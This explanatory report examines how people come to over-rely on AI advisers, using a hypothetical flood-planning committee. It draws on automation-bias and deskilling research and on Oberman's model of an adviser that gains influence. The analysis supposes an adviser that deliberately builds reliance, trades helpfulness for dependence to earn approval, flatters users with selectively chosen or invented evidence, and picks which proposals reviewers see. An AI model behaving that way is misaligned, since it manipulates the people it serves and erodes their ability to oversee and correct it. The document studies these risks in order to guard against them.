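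Review also stays worthwhile for longer when the stakes are high. If a wrong recommendation on the tidal barrier would waste its full cost of 480 million, and an engineering review costs 2 million and catches half of errors, the review pays for itself until the adviser has got 118 barrier recommendations right. The city will build only one barrier, so it will never reach that number. Committee members who count pump schedules toward the 118 would drop the review while it is still worth its cost.

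The barrier recommendation also scored best among many options, so it is more likely than a typical forecast to contain an error that makes it look better than it is. An adviser that was deliberately building reliance could give accurate advice until an important question came up.

### Automation bias

In the 1990s, Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka used the term "automation bias" for the habit of letting a computer's output replace one's own search for information. In simulated flight tasks, they and their colleagues saw people miss problems that an automated aid failed to flag and follow its wrong instructions even when other instruments contradicted it. John Lee and Katrina See argued in 2004 that people rely on trust when a system is too complex to understand fully, and that their trust should match what the system can do. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the field in 2010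 and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions do not prevent it.

Trust is only one cause of deference. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) defines overreliance as a behaviour, regardless of how people feel about the system. A councillor who doubts the adviser's figures may still accept them to save an evening's work. By this definition, a councillor who trusts the adviser completely but still checks its figures is not overrelying on it.

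Ibrahim and colleagues also used three language models to label 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI. They counted a report as overreliance only when all three models agreed. The yearly number of overreliance incidents rose between 2015 and 2025, as AI use spread. The count doesn't show whether more people were using AI or each user was deferring more. Distinguishing the two takes data on how people behave as they gain experience.

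### What changes as people gain experience

The most direct data come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyses how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code carries out actions, so it isn't an adviser, but by default it has to ask the user to approve each one. An approval is therefore similar to a controller's decision about a single option. Users can also turn on full auto-approval.

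People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20 percent of them. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40 percent. The rise was gradual, which is consistent with people slowly building up trust. But people also became more likely to interrupt the agent while it was working as they gained experience. Users with about 10 sessions interrupted in 5 percent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), and experienced users in around 9 percent.

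Anthropic interprets this as experienced users switching from approving every step to watching for trouble. The figures fit that interpretation, but they don't show that the watching works, because they leave out the errors that users missed. Users supplied missing technical context or a correction in only about a third of interruptions. Another 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

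Part of the trend could have other causes. Manual approval is the default, so some people may have taken a while to find the setting they wanted. The experience figures also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the start.

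Some of the extra delegation was probably justified. Among Anthropic staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. However, Claude itself judged which sessions had succeeded, so the success rate is not fully independent evidence.

The threshold calculation suggests that people should check most where mistakes would do the most harm. Among customers who build their own products on Claude, people had some involvement in 87 percent of the AI's actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on highly complex ones. Mistakes in complex tasks aren't necessarily more harmful, and it is harder to approve every step of a long task. Even so, a reviewer is probably more likely to miss something in the complex tasks, because they got less attention.

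Anthropic warns that software may be a special case because people can run a program and see whether it works. Trust may develop more slowly or differently in fields where checking an answer takes as much expertise as producing it, and flood planning is much closer to those fields than to software.

### Handing over personal decisions

Personal advice is also hard to test, and people often ask chatbots for it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Claude models to rate 1.5 million conversations from Anthropic's consumer chat service during one week of December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, or in which people handed over their moral judgements or personal decisions. They counted handing over decisions as severe when somebody relied on the chatbot for many choices in different parts of their life.

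Severe cases of each kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Moderate and severe cases together appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in less than 1 percent of those about software development. People who handed over decisions usually asked for instructions outright and accepted what they got. Some sent messages that Claude had drafted and came back to say they regretted it. Signs that a person had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018 percent of conversations. The true rate is probably higher, because many people who regret following advice never tell the chatbot.

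Sharma and colleagues applied the same ratings to more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share rated moderate or severe rose over the year, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent. It also rose within the riskiest subject areas, so a shift toward personal topics can't fully explain the increase.

This is weak evidence that individuals defer more as they gain experience, because the data don't follow anyone from one conversation to the next. The people who leave ratings may have changed during the year, or may have become more willing to describe their problems. Sharma and colleagues are concerned with cases where following the chatbot takes people away from the facts or from what they value. They don't treat deference as harmful in itself, since a patient loses nothing by following good medical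 advice.

### When people trust an adviser too little

People also ignore good advice, and a single visible mistake can cause this. In the earlier calculation, an error after 198 correct answers should raise the expected error rate from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 100. Checking would then be worthwhile for roughly another 200 answers if the adviser made no further mistakes. A sensible committee would resume its checks but keep using the adviser.

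Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in 2015 that people often react more strongly than this. After watching a forecasting program make mistakes, participants became less willing to rely on it than on a human forecaster, even if they had seen the program outperform the human. The researchers called this "algorithm aversion". Ibrahim and colleagues list other reasons people rely too little on a system, such as overestimating their own ability or being unable to see how it reached its answer. Relying too little also made people less accurate in the experiment on fake hotel reviews.

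In a 2018 follow-up, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were more willing to use an imperfect program when they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. An adviser always gives people that freedom, so they may be less averse to it than to a system whose answers they must accept unchanged.

People also seem readier to take advice from an AI than to let it act for them. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people in the United States and Britain eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three chatbot advisers. The researchers based the replies on a questionnaire about each participant's values. Participants then considered new tasks and said which adviser they would use, if any. They chose no adviser 12 percent of the time when it would only advise them and 38 percent of the time when it would act for them.

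When choosing whom to ask about a dilemma, participants most often picked the adviser that reasoned from the participants' own values but recommended the opposite decision, so they weren't simply looking for agreement. The later tasks were hypothetical, and the experiment did not follow reliance over time. Still, the difference between 12 and 38 percent suggests that people's caution about AI agents protects them less when a system only advises.

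The same person can show both aversion and excessive deference, because trust depends on the errors people notice. A flood adviser that puts a well-known street in the wrong district may lose the committee's confidence, even if the error is harmless. If it underestimates a storm surge that doesn't come for thirty years, nobody will notice the error until then. The committee would then trust the adviser least on local details, which its members can check, and most on the forecasts they can't check.

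### Do people lose the skill to check?

A committee that has deferred for years may no longer be able to judge a plan even when it wants to. Researchers call this loss of the ability to work unaided, through disuse, "deskilling". The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

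*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI assistance for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. Each doctor had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the introduction, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was used, so the researchers could compare examinations done without it in the three months before and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 percent of 648 afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

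Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI assistance raised detection by 8.1 points. If that gain and the 6-point loss both held in the same clinic, patients would be worse off overall unless at least 43 percent of examinations used the AI.

The study did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure, so the drop may have other causes. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male. The decline remained after adjustment for age and sex, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that seasonal changes or other differences between patients could still explain it. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so there was no sign that doctors were missing more of the most worrying growths.

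A newer trial did not show the same decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 13 doctors in Norway performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

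| Group | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results differed significantly between the first phase and the last. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of about 5 points, so the trial doesn't rule out a moderate loss of skill. Those doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, and they may not have relied on it enough to get out of practice. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, which makes their group's result less certain.

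The two studies also measured different outcomes and had different patterns of exposure to AI. The Polish doctors switched between days with AI and days without it, while the Norwegian doctors had one long period of each. Switching might affect attention in a way that has little to do with lasting skill. Neither study tested whether doctors became worse at noticing the AI's mistakes, which is the skill that matters most for supervising an adviser.

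Losing a skill also isn't always a problem. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a satellite navigation user who forgets how to steer by the stars. Ibrahim and colleagues accept similar losses when a tool is very reliable and replaces one narrow skill, as a calculator does. They worry more about language models, which are less dependable and can take over writing, reasoning and judgement at once. The flood committee can do without knowing how to compute water levels by hand, but it still needs to know how to recognise implausible ones.

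### Does overseeing AI wear people down?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising AI damages the abilities that supervision requires. They build on a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge on the "ironies of automation", in which she argued that as a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is going on, but still has to step in when something unusual goes wrong.

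Mitchell and colleagues present no new data, and the support for their argument varies from step to step.

| Step in the argument | Support |
|---|---|
| Reviewers take shortcuts | Measured: experienced developers assumed that a coding agent would do what its plan described |
| Using AI weakens skills and critical thinking | Partly measured, mostly in people using AI for their own tasks |
| Reviewers who rarely need to step in lose track of the work | Older automation research and recent accounts from developers |
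| Long-term supervision makes people miss more AI errors | Mostly inferred from the other steps |
| Careless approvals train AI to produce work that is easier to approve | Inferred: a "potential" feedback loop |

The fourth step matters most for an adviser. The colonoscopy results concern doctors working without AI, and the Claude Code figures measure how often users stepped in, not how often they should have. A direct test would plant known errors in an adviser's output and check whether the same reviewers caught fewer of them after a year. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors this way to monitor reviewers at work.

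Reviewer fatigue adds to the known problems with rewarding an adviser for human approval. A tired reviewer may approve any explanation that reads smoothly, and training on those approvals can favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Such outputs make careful review less likely, so the next round of approvals is even less reliable.

Sharma and colleagues provide evidence on part of the loop. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations rated moderate or severe, so training directly on users' approval could encourage more such conversations. But developers usually train on a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer. In a test with 360 artificial prompts designed to invite Claude to take over people's judgements, choosing the answers that one of Anthropic's preference models scored highest made little difference to how often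 Claude did so. This suggests that, at least for that preference model, the loop is weaker than users' approval alone would imply, but also that the model did little to discourage the behaviour.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a long and fast-moving plan. This reply applies less to an adviser, because an option list is more like a page of search results. The flood committee reads one table instead of approving a stream of requests, so it is less prone to fatigue. Its engineers can still lose their skills if the adviser draws up every plan and they only review the results.

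Such a loss could cancel out an improvement in the adviser. Suppose the adviser is wrong 5 percent of the time and the engineers catch 80 percent of its errors, so 1 percent of its answers are uncaught errors. A better version is wrong only 1.5 percent of the time, but the engineers are now out of practice and catch just 20 percent of its errors. Uncaught errors rise to 1.2 percent of answers. If the new version were wrong only 1 percent of the time, they would fall to 0.8 percent and the city would gain a little. The outcome depends on how quickly people get worse at catching errors as errors become rarer, which neither the colonoscopy studies nor the Claude data measured.

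## Can an adviser gain control over someone who is free to refuse?

The flood committee can reject any piece of advice, but it may consult the adviser every week for years. If it overrules the adviser less and less often, its freedom to refuse protects it less, even though it still has that freedom. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) describes a driver who stops checking an assistant's directions because they are usually right. A year later, the driver follows the route turn by turn and could not work it out alone. No single set of directions did any harm, and the driver still wants to go to the same places.

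Oberman, of McGill University and LawZero, built a mathematical model of such a relationship. Other researchers had already modelled how habits and trust grow with use. Oberman wanted to know which safeguards still limit the worst possible adviser when its messages can make a person more reliant on it.

### The two equations

The model runs in rounds, which for the committee could be weekly meetings. In round t, the world is in state xₜ and the adviser sends a message mₜ. The influence coefficient εₜ is the share of the committee's behaviour that currently follows the advice. The next state of the world is drawn from a mixture of two sets of probabilities:

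xₜ₊₁ ~ (1 − εₜ) T₀(· | xₜ) + εₜ D(· | xₜ, mₜ).

T₀ gives the chance of each possible next state if the committee does what it would have done without an adviser. D gives those chances if the committee does what the message directs. The committee follows the advice with probability ε and its own plan otherwise, so with ε at 0.2 it follows the advice 20 percent of the time. Messages change nothing when ε is 0, and when ε is 1 the adviser is in effect an agent that acts through the committee.

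The second equation describes how influence changes:

εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)εₜ + η(mₜ)(1 − εₜ).

Here δ is the fraction of influence that fades each round, and η(mₜ) is how strongly the message builds reliance. Flattering or dependence-building messages have a high η. The factor 1 − εₜ shrinks as influence grows, so each further gain is smaller. If ε is 0.2, δ is 0.05 and η is 0.1, the next value of ε is 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.27. If the adviser keeps sending messages with the same η, influence settles at η/(η + δ), which is two-thirds in this example.

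### What a person can still guarantee

Oberman defines a person's power as the best result they can be sure of, whatever the adviser says. In symbols, the guarantee is

W(x, ε) = max over π of min over σ of V(π, σ).

The person chooses a plan π, and the adviser chooses its messages σ to make the person's total score over all rounds, V, as low as possible. A result in the next round counts γ times as much as one in this round, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The plan can depend on everything that has happened so far except the content of the messages. The calculation holds ε fixed at its current level.

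In a flood-city version of the paper's smallest example, the committee decides each week whether to have its engineers inspect a stretch of river wall. An inspection takes effort but is worth 1 to the committee, and skipping it is worth 0. Without advice, the committee would always inspect. If the adviser always recommends skipping, the committee still inspects with probability 1 − ε, so its guaranteed expected value is 1 − ε per week.

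An adviser that always recommended inspecting would do no damage, and the committee would score 1 every week. The committee's guarantee would still be only 1 − ε, because it couldn't resist if the adviser changed its recommendation. Oberman takes this standard from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who regards people as unfree when somebody has the power to interfere with them at will, even if they never use it. A patient who relies on an excellent doctor also has a low guarantee, so a fall in the guarantee measures vulnerability, and may involve no harm.

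The definition covers every possible way of scoring outcomes, so it needs no assumption about what people typically want. In earlier theorems about AI systems seeking power, Alexander Turner and colleagues averaged over a range of possible goals. Critics objected that the results depended heavily on the choice of average.

The first main result is that more influence never raises the guarantee. An adviser with more influence can always imitate one with less by sometimes recommending what the person was going to do anyway. Suppose ε rises from 0.2 to 0.5. If the adviser recommends skipping in 40 percent of its messages and repeats the committee's own choice in the rest, the committee skips with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, the same as when ε was 0.2 and every message recommended skipping. The adviser can therefore still do the worst it could do at 0.2, and it can also do worse. The proof requires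 that the adviser can recommend any action open to the person, which is realistic for a chatbot. If the adviser could send only advice that improved on the person's own choices, more influence could raise the guarantee.

The guarantee can be at most ε/(1 − γ)² below what the person could achieve alone. With γ at 0.9, the highest possible total score is 10, and an influence ε of only 0.05 could lower the score by up to 5. A small influence can do this much damage because it acts in every round, and one bad decision can spoil all the rounds after it. Where decisions are separate, as with the weekly inspections, an influence of 0.05 lowers the score by only 5 percent.

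### When building reliance pays

To find out whether an adviser would increase its influence, Oberman supposes that its training rewards approval. In each round it earns

r = q(m) + αε,

where q(m) is the approval that the message's content earns and α is the extra approval that comes from full reliance. The assumption behind α is that people who already defer to an adviser question its answers less and so rate them higher.

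The adviser has two choices. It can give its most helpful answer, which earns the most approval now and builds no reliance. Or it can cultivate, meaning that it sends a slightly less useful message that makes the person more reliant. Cultivating costs c in immediate approval but raises influence by η(1 − ε). Without decay, this gain earns αη(1 − ε) in every later round, and the discounted number of later rounds is γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ). Cultivating therefore pays when

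αη(1 − ε) × γ/(1 − γ) > c.

When the adviser has no influence yet, this holds if γ exceeds c/(αη + c). In the paper's example, α = 1, c = 0.1 and η = 0.01, so the threshold is 0.1/0.11 ≈ 0.909. An adviser with γ = 0.95 is patient enough, because its first cultivating message loses 0.1 in approval but gains 0.01 × 0.95/0.05 = 0.19 in later approval.

The gain shrinks as influence grows, because less room is left. After 63 cultivating rounds, influence is 0.469 and one more such message would earn 0.1009, just above its cost. After 64, influence is 0.474 and the next would earn 0.0999, so the adviser stops. The exact stopping level, where gain and cost are equal, is 1 − c(1 − γ)/(αηγ), or about 0.47. More patient advisers go further:

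| Patience γ | Rounds that matter, roughly 1/(1 − γ) | Cultivating rounds | Final influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 64 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 229 | 0.90 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 459 | 0.99 |

The city would not learn of this from approval ratings. If the most helpful answer is rated 1, ratings drop to 0.9 when cultivation begins, pass 1 in the twelfth round, and settle at 1.47 once the adviser returns to giving its best answers. By then the committee's guarantee has fallen from 1 to 0.53 per week.

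The reward gives the adviser a reason to gain influence but no reason to misuse it. In the example, Oberman assumes that both the helpful answer and the cultivating message push the person toward the worse action. A third message, which recommends the better action, earns as much approval as the helpful answer. Once it has stopped cultivating, an adviser that seeks only approval would do equally well by recommending inspections. The theorem therefore predicts that the committee becomes vulnerable, but any damage would need another cause.

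If reliance fades over time, the patience threshold becomes c/(αη + c(1 − δ)). If the committee lost 5 percent of its reliance each round, the threshold would rise to 0.952, and an adviser with γ = 0.95 would never cultivate. Decay that is too weak to prevent cultivation can make it permanent, because the adviser has to replace the reliance that fades. In one case that Oberman computed, with η = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the adviser never stops cultivating and influence stays at two-thirds.

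### A safe answer and a safe relationship

A developer cannot certify an adviser before launch just by showing that the committee currently ignores most of its advice and that no message can change the committee's behaviour by more than the adviser's current influence, ε, allows. The first condition is true at launch, but the adviser's later messages can change that. Every possible message meets the second condition, because messages affect behaviour only through ε.

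A stricter inspector could set a fixed limit on how far any message may move the committee from its own plan. This would catch a forceful recommendation made after the adviser had gained influence, but could miss the messages that built that influence, because a message can build reliance while recommending exactly what the committee already planned to do. For example, the adviser might praise the committee's inspection schedule and offer to draw up the next one, and an inspector reading only that message would find nothing wrong with it.

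Oberman proves that knowing an adviser's starting level of influence is not enough to put a limit on the loss. Suppose a developer claims that a committee will never lose more than 90 percent of its guarantee to an adviser that has no influence at launch. If the example's other numbers stay the same, the claim is false for any γ above 0.9901. Any other limit below 100 percent would also fail, at a different γ.

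The proof applies only to checks that leave out how long the relationship will last. A check that included the deployment's length, the training reward and how fast reliance grows could be informative, since the same model predicts no cultivation when γ is 0.90. The theorem also doesn't cover a city that keeps measuring its reliance after launch and responds to what it finds.

### What a cap on influence limits

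Oberman compares two safeguards that the conversation cannot weaken. The first is a fixed cap on ε. The committee can't create one just by resolving to follow the advice less than 10 percent of the time, because the adviser's messages weaken that resolve. It could instead draw lots before each meeting to decide whether to see any advice, so that it makes nine decisions in ten without it.

A cap on ε limits how much of the guarantee the person can lose from any point onward. With a cap of 0.1, the inspection committee always keeps at least 90 percent of its guarantee. Where decisions have lasting effects, the general limit on the loss is the cap divided by (1 − γ)², which is informative only when the cap is below 1 − γ, or 0.05 when γ is 0.95. The adviser would still have an incentive to cultivate up to the cap.

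It also can't reverse what the adviser has already brought about. Suppose the city owns a meadow where floodwater can spread, and the committee would choose to keep it every round. The adviser always recommends selling it to a builder, and nobody can undo the sale. If the adviser's influence is capped at 1 percent, the chance of a sale is 1 in 100 each round, and the chance that the city has sold the meadow after 300 rounds is about 95 percent.

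Calculated from launch day, the same risk looks modest. If the meadow is worth 1 per round and γ is 0.95, keeping it forever is worth 20. The expected loss under the cap is about 3.2, within the theorem's limit of 4, because most of the loss comes late and is heavily discounted. But for people living in the city after 300 rounds, the meadow is almost certainly gone for good. Both calculations are correct, but using only the launch-day one would give future residents very little weight.

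An institution has to enforce the cap, and its members may use advisers themselves. Oberman accepts that his guarantee covers one relationship and does not show that caps would hold across a whole society. A cap also blocks good advice as often as bad.

### What a memory reset limits

The second safeguard is a periodic reset, which returns influence to its starting level after a fixed number of rounds. It works by leaving the adviser too little time to profit from reliance. In a session of τ rounds that starts with no influence, a cultivating message in the first round earns

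αη(γ + γ² + … + γ^(τ−1)).

With the example's numbers, this comes to 0.0973 in a 15-round session and 0.1020 in a 16-round session. The cost is 0.1, so the best strategy for the adviser is never to cultivate in sessions of 15 rounds and to cultivate in sessions of 16. Nothing dramatic happens at that boundary, however, because the adviser cultivates only once in a 16-round session. Applying the same calculation to longer sessions gives a gradual rise:

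| Session length | Cultivating rounds | Influence at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 30 | 12 | 0.11 |
| 60 | 34 | 0.29 |
| 120 | 60 | 0.45 |
| No limit | 64 | 0.47 |

A reset removes one motive for gaining influence but doesn't limit how much influence the adviser can gain. An adviser with another motive, such as a supplier's instruction to sell barriers, could still gain influence quickly within a session. Someone who begins each session already trusting the adviser is also exposed to its influence from the first round. Resets also can't recover the meadow once it is sold. If the adviser always recommends selling, each new session brings another chance of a sale, so a sale becomes practically certain over enough sessions.

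Oberman describes the reset as a memory wipe, but the reset has to undo the person's reliance on the adviser. Deleting the adviser's record of past conversations won't do that if the committee comes back the next week with the same habits. The adviser's incentive to build reliance would still disappear if the developer scored each session separately in training, because the adviser would then gain nothing from reliance that helped it in a later session. The low-bandwidth oracle also depends on separate scoring. Wiping the adviser's memory also deletes useful information, such as the committee's earlier questions and the constraints it has already explained.

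### Helpful answers can build reliance too

As of early October 2026, no one seems to have published a reply to the model or a direct test of it on people. Its value therefore depends on how well its assumptions fit real relationships, and Oberman calls his influence equation a caricature.

The most doubtful assumption is that a helpful answer builds no reliance. The driver at the start of the paper stopped checking because the directions were good, without flattery or manipulation. But in the equations, an adviser that always gives its best answer has an η of 0, so its influence never grows, and it fades if there is any decay. That conflicts with the evidence that people delegate more as they gain experience with a useful system.

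If good answers also build reliance, an adviser can gain influence without sacrificing quality. Suppose influence starts at zero, each good answer closes a thousandth of the remaining gap to full influence, and nothing fades. After 1,000 answers, influence would be 0.63, whatever the adviser's patience or reward. Scoring each session separately would not prevent this, although a cap would still work. An adviser below the patience threshold will therefore not sacrifice quality to gain influence, but it may gain just as much by being useful.

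Oberman's equation also leaves out mistakes, so an adviser keeps its influence even after it floods half the city. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) treats trust as learned from outcomes, and tests models by whether they reproduce the sharp loss of trust after a visible error. Oberman deliberately left out the quality of advice because he wanted guarantees that hold even when the advice is worthless. This is reasonable for a worst-case limit but not for predicting behaviour. An adviser that lost influence with each visible error would have a reason to be accurate, but only where people can check.

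### One number for compliance

A single influence coefficient assumes that a person defers equally on every decision, but people defer on some subjects and not on others. Park and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that people may be less willing to rely on algorithms for subjective tasks. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) concludes from earlier research that models of repeated reliance should let reliance change over time and differ between people.

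These differences matter most for the cap. Suppose the committee makes 100 decisions a year, 90 about pump schedules and 10 about permanent works. If the committee ignores the adviser's advice on pumps and always follows it on permanent works, its average compliance is 10 percent. A city that monitored only the average would believe it had met a 10 percent cap, although the adviser had decided everything that can't be undone. The theorem requires the cap to hold in every round, so the city would have to measure compliance separately for decisions with lasting effects.

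### Does reading the advice protect people?

In the model, people either comply with a message or act as if they had never seen it. Real people also use advice to make their own plans. For example, a driver told to turn might infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Oberman shows that a person who makes the best use of the messages can guarantee at least as much as one who ignores their content, since ignoring them is always an option. The two guarantees are the same when influence is 0 and when it is 1. He leaves open whether the guarantee for the person who uses the messages falls steadily in between.

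An adviser can also influence people through the content of its advice. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who updates her beliefs perfectly by Bayes' rule but does not know that the chatbot flatters her. She begins undecided between a true and a false claim. In each of 100 rounds, she voices an opinion drawn from her current beliefs, and the chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60 percent chance of favouring the true claim. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random, while a sycophantic one reports whichever best supports the opinion she has just voiced. In one version, the sycophantic chatbot may also invent evidence.

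Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99 percent sure of the false claim. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened in half of conversations when every reply was sycophantic and the chatbot could make things up. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, it happened noticeably more often than with the impartial chatbot.

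Forbidding the chatbot to invent evidence reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. When the user voices the false claim, at least one of the two pieces of evidence supports it with probability 1 − 0.6² = 64 percent, so the chatbot can usually agree with her truthfully. She assumes the evidence she hears was picked at random, in which case it would favour the false claim only 40 percent of the time, so she grows more confident in the claim. The chatbot's only aim is to convince her that whatever she currently believes is right.

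Users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic did better but were still vulnerable. Probability theory implies that if such a user starts undecided and has correct beliefs about the chatbot's behaviour, she will become 99 percent sure of a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over the degrees of sycophancy she considers possible. A flood committee is unlikely to understand its adviser that accurately.

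### Does reliance really raise approval?

The incentive to cultivate depends on α, the extra approval that reliance brings, whose value Oberman assumes. If α is zero, no adviser in the model cultivates, however patient it is. The example's value of 1 is large, because a fully reliant person then rates the best answer twice as highly as an independent person does. With γ at 0.95 and the other numbers unchanged, cultivation benefits the adviser only if α exceeds 0.53, so halving the assumed effect would remove the incentive.

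The nearest evidence comes from Sharma and colleagues, who found that users gave above-average ratings to conversations in which the AI risked taking over their judgement. Positive ratings were still more common than average when users had adopted false beliefs, but less common when users had visibly acted against their own values and showed signs of regret. People therefore seem to approve of influence they don't notice until they come to regret it.

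None of this measures α, because the ratings cover whole conversations and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. Measuring it would require giving identical answers to people who rely on the adviser to different degrees, ideally after randomly assigning them to a period of heavy or light use. Even a large α would show only that the incentive exists. The theorem describes the best possible strategy for earning approval, which training might not find, particularly if developers reward each reply or conversation separately.

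### When skills fade

Oberman assumes that the person's unaided behaviour stays as good as it was on launch day. He acknowledges that people lose skills they don't use, and that neither a cap nor a reset would prevent this.

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model skill and reliance together. Let θ be a person's skill and θₐ the AI's, both between 0 and 1, and let p be the share of tasks the person hands to the AI. The two quantities change at the rates

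skill: θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

delegation: κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²].

The first bracket is positive when a person gains more skill from practice than they lose from disuse, and Δ sets how fast unused skill decays. The second bracket is positive when the person's errors are larger than the AI's, so people delegate more when the AI performs better than they do and less when it performs worse, at a speed set by κ. The terms outside the brackets keep both quantities between 0 and 1.

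In the long run, this feedback leads a person either to become highly skilled and delegate nothing or to lose their skill and delegate everything. For someone exactly as skilled as the AI, the threshold between these outcomes is a delegated share of (1 − θₐ)/(1 − θₐ + Δθₐ), where θₐ is the AI's skill. With Δ at 2 and θₐ at 0.5, such a person keeps improving if they delegate less than a third of tasks and eventually loses the skill if they delegate more. With θₐ at 0.8, the threshold falls to 11 percent. Huang and Vishnoi prove more generally that a better AI enlarges the range of starting points that lead to lost skill, and overestimating the AI has the same effect.

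The AI in this model has no incentive to win anyone over, so removing the approval reward would not help. The model is purely theoretical, and one of its assumptions may make delegation look worse than it is. It assumes that a person who practises without AI eventually becomes perfect, and so overtakes any imperfect AI. If an AI forecasts floods better than any engineer ever could, delegating the forecasts to it might improve results permanently, although the engineers would still lose the ability to check them. Huang and Vishnoi describe how to test their model by recording how much people delegate and occasionally giving them tasks to do alone. Similar records could show how quickly an adviser's influence grows and fades.

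### When wants change

Oberman also assumes that the person's wants stay fixed and leaves changes in them to future work. Suppose the committee starts out wanting to protect the old town's view of the river, but after years of reading cost comparisons it no longer cares about the view. It then chooses higher walls without any pressure. Judging this choice only by the committee's new standards would miss the loss of something it used to value, but judging only by its original standards would count every well-founded change of mind as a loss.

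Changes in what people want or value are hard to detect. The political theorist Steven Lukes argued in 1974 that shaping what people want is a form of power, and people subject to it may have no complaint to report. Sharma and colleagues looked for users who recognised during a conversation that the chatbot had distorted their value judgements, and found none. They caution that people may notice such a change only years later, if at all.

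## What happens when human decisions are much slower than the adviser?

Suppose the city builds its tidal barrier and keeps the adviser to help run the flood defences. During a storm, the adviser recommends when to close gates, start pumps and release stored water, and the duty engineers decide. Even if the engineers have good judgement and don't trust the adviser too much, they can lose control of the decisions because recommendations arrive faster than they can consider them.

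### The cost of waiting

If the adviser takes 1 minute to produce a recommendation and the engineers take 30 minutes to decide, each cycle lasts 31 minutes. An equally capable agent that acted immediately would complete 31 cycles in that time. If developers make the AI ten times faster, a recommendation takes 6 seconds, but the engineers' cycle still takes 30.1 minutes, which is only 3 percent faster. An agent with the same speedup would complete 301 cycles in that time.

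Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. If people account for a fraction h of the time a process takes, improving the machine can speed up the process by at most a factor of 1/h. Here h is 30/31, so even an instant adviser would make the engineers only 1.03 times as fast.

The ratio of 31 holds only if acting takes no time. If a gate takes 20 minutes to close, the agent's cycle lasts 21 minutes and the engineers' 51, so the agent is only 2.4 times as fast. For a barrier that takes ten years to build, the engineers' extra half hour makes no difference. The gap is widest in fields such as software and financial trading, where carrying out a decision is almost as quick as computing it.

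A faster adviser also produces more to review. A reviewer who spends half an hour on each proposal can review 16 in an eight-hour day. If the adviser makes 160 proposals a day, reviewing them all leaves three minutes for each. If the reviewer still spends half an hour on each, 144 go unreviewed every day, and after a five-day week the backlog is 720 proposals, or 45 days' work.

Suppose a half-hour review catches 80 percent of errors and a three-minute one catches 20 percent. Skimming all 160 proposals then catches 20 percent of the errors, while properly reviewing a random 16 in the same time catches only 8 percent. But if the reviewer can pick out 16 proposals that account for half the possible damage, reviewing those properly prevents 40 percent of it. If the adviser picks them instead, it controls what people look at.

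### How a veto thins out

The city is unlikely to abolish the engineers' veto outright. It will more probably adopt shortcuts, each of which seems reasonable at the time.

| Arrangement | What it takes to stop a bad proposal |
|---|---|
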